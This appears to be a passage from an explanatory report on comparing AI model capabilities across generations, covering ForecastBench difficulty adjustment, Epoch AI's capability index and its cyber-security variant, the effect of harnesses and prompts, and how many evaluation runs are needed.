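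The error can be large enough to affect comparisons between generations. By Dominus's figures, the average difficulty of the market questions rose from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August. If two average models of equal skill had answered sets that differed by this much, the one with the harder set would look better by about 0.007. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated that the best models improved by 0.015 a year on market questions, so the error would equal about five months of progress. The error is smaller for strong forecasters.

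The method also needs shared questions to link the forecasters, either directly or through other forecasters. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who had made their predictions in July 2024. The two could be compared only through other models that had answered some of the same questions as each.

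In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time". The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Even after the correction, readers can go wrong by comparing published scores from different dates. ForecastBench now converts the adjusted score to an index from 0 to 100, on which higher is better:

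index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score)

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. As the pool of questions became harder, the average γ that the formula adds back rose by 37%. Comparing an old model's April index with a new model's August index would therefore understate the gain, so both figures have to come from the same day's leaderboard.

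### Linking different benchmarks

Sometimes two generations haven't even taken the same kind of test. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the underlying formula:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

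The slope α matters because the same gain in capability can raise a model's score much more on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The scale depends on models that have been tested on several of the benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50% on one benchmark and a new model scores 50% on another. If a third model scores 70% on the first benchmark and 30% on the second, the second is harder and the new model is better. Without a model tested on both benchmarks, the two scores of 50% can't be compared.

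The *Cyber-ECI* is a version of the general index that measures security skills. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and refitted everything. In June, using an earlier set of about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview is probably further ahead, although the intervals overlap.

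The main assumption is that a single number can describe a model's ability on all the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found this roughly true, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. In security, a model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities could likewise be a poor guide to its skill at finding them. Most of the benchmarks in June measured exploitation, so the Cyber-ECI can't supply the missing count for Firefox, where the models were looking for bugs.

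Epoch AI also has to decide what counts as a perfect score. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. This raises GPT-5.5's score, based on 120 successes in 898 tasks, from 13% to 21%.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
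| Frozen snapshot | Depletion and new code | Contamination and saturation | Bias from the choice of known bugs |
| Both models on the new target | Differences between the two targets | The effect of earlier searches on the mix of bugs | Runs of the older model |
| All four cells | Differences between targets, and it measures their size | Contamination, mainly in one cell | Two more sets of runs |
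| Reintroduced bugs | The loss of fixed bugs | Memory of the fixes | Bugs that no longer work or look planted |
| Shared anchor items | Differences between the other items | Changes in the anchors' context | A risk that the anchors leak |
| Difficulty adjustment | Average differences between questions | Questions that are harder for some models only | Errors from a chain of indirect comparisons |
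| Linked benchmarks | Differences in difficulty and slope | Differences between harnesses | The assumption of a single ability |

FrontierCyber uses the second design, running both models on one current snapshot. The full four-cell design requires more runs, but it is the only one in the table that directly measures how much the target has changed for each model.

### Running an old model again

The second and third designs both need the older model, so testers have to run it before its owner withdraws it. CAFA could use stored predictions instead, but old bug reports can't replace a rerun because the model wrote them before the later code existed.

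An open-weight model is a safer long-term reference because anyone can keep a copy. Testers could run it in every round, as CASP did with ColabFold. Its scores would show whether the target has become easier or harder for that model, but the difficulty may not have changed by the same amount for a much stronger one.

Testers also need to record which version they ran. Epoch AI found that the name Mythos Preview covered results from two versions, an early checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. The early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about Mythos.

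### Harnesses built for one generation

A harness that suits the new model may not suit the old one. Suppose the old model solves 40% of tasks in the harness built for it and 30% in the one built for the new model, while the new model solves 45% in the old harness and 60% in the new. The gain is 5 percentage points if both models use the old harness, 30 if both use the new one, and 20 if each uses its own. A customer who upgrades both the model and the harness would see the 20-point gain, but part of it comes from the engineers who improved the harness.

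Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows that keeping the tasks fixed doesn't isolate the model's gain. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, the success rate was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The tasks stayed the same, but the harness changed along with the models, and Irregular credits the rise to better models, training data and tools.

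The contents of the prompt can also affect a model's score more than a generation of progress does. Dominus compared ForecastBench runs in which models got the same questions with and without the current market price. Including the price raised their index on market questions by a median of 15.7 points. By comparison, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the best models' overall index rose by 2.4 points in the year to October 2025.

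OpenAI changed its setup for a set of hacking puzzles between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI keeps the two sets of results separate, which avoids mistaking the effect of the new setup for an improvement in the model. But no model has results from both setups, so the puzzles can't be used to compare the two generations directly.

### How many runs?

If every cell gets n runs, and the counts from single runs have a standard deviation of s, the margin of error on the model effect is

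95% margin = 1.96 × s / √n

In the invented codebase, where chance acts on each bug separately, s is about 4.7. One run per cell would give a model effect of 37.9 ± 9.2, enough to show a clear gain. It would take about 19 runs per cell to show that the gain really differs between the two snapshots (40 against 35.75).

Real searches vary more, since a whole run can go badly if the model starts in the wrong place. In one of the harness studies, two runs of one model differed by a third. With that much variation, s for a count of 85 would be around 20, and the margin on one run per cell would be 39, larger than the gain. Reducing the margin to 10 would take 16 runs per cell, or 64 in all.

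The cost of 64 runs depends on the task. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* puts the cost of testing one method at about $250 for five passes through 400 questions, so 64 passes would cost around $3,200. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on one search of the Linux kernel, so 64 searches would cost about $77 million. For a target like that, testers would have to run both models on the same random sample of the code, and they might miss bugs that involve files outside the sample.
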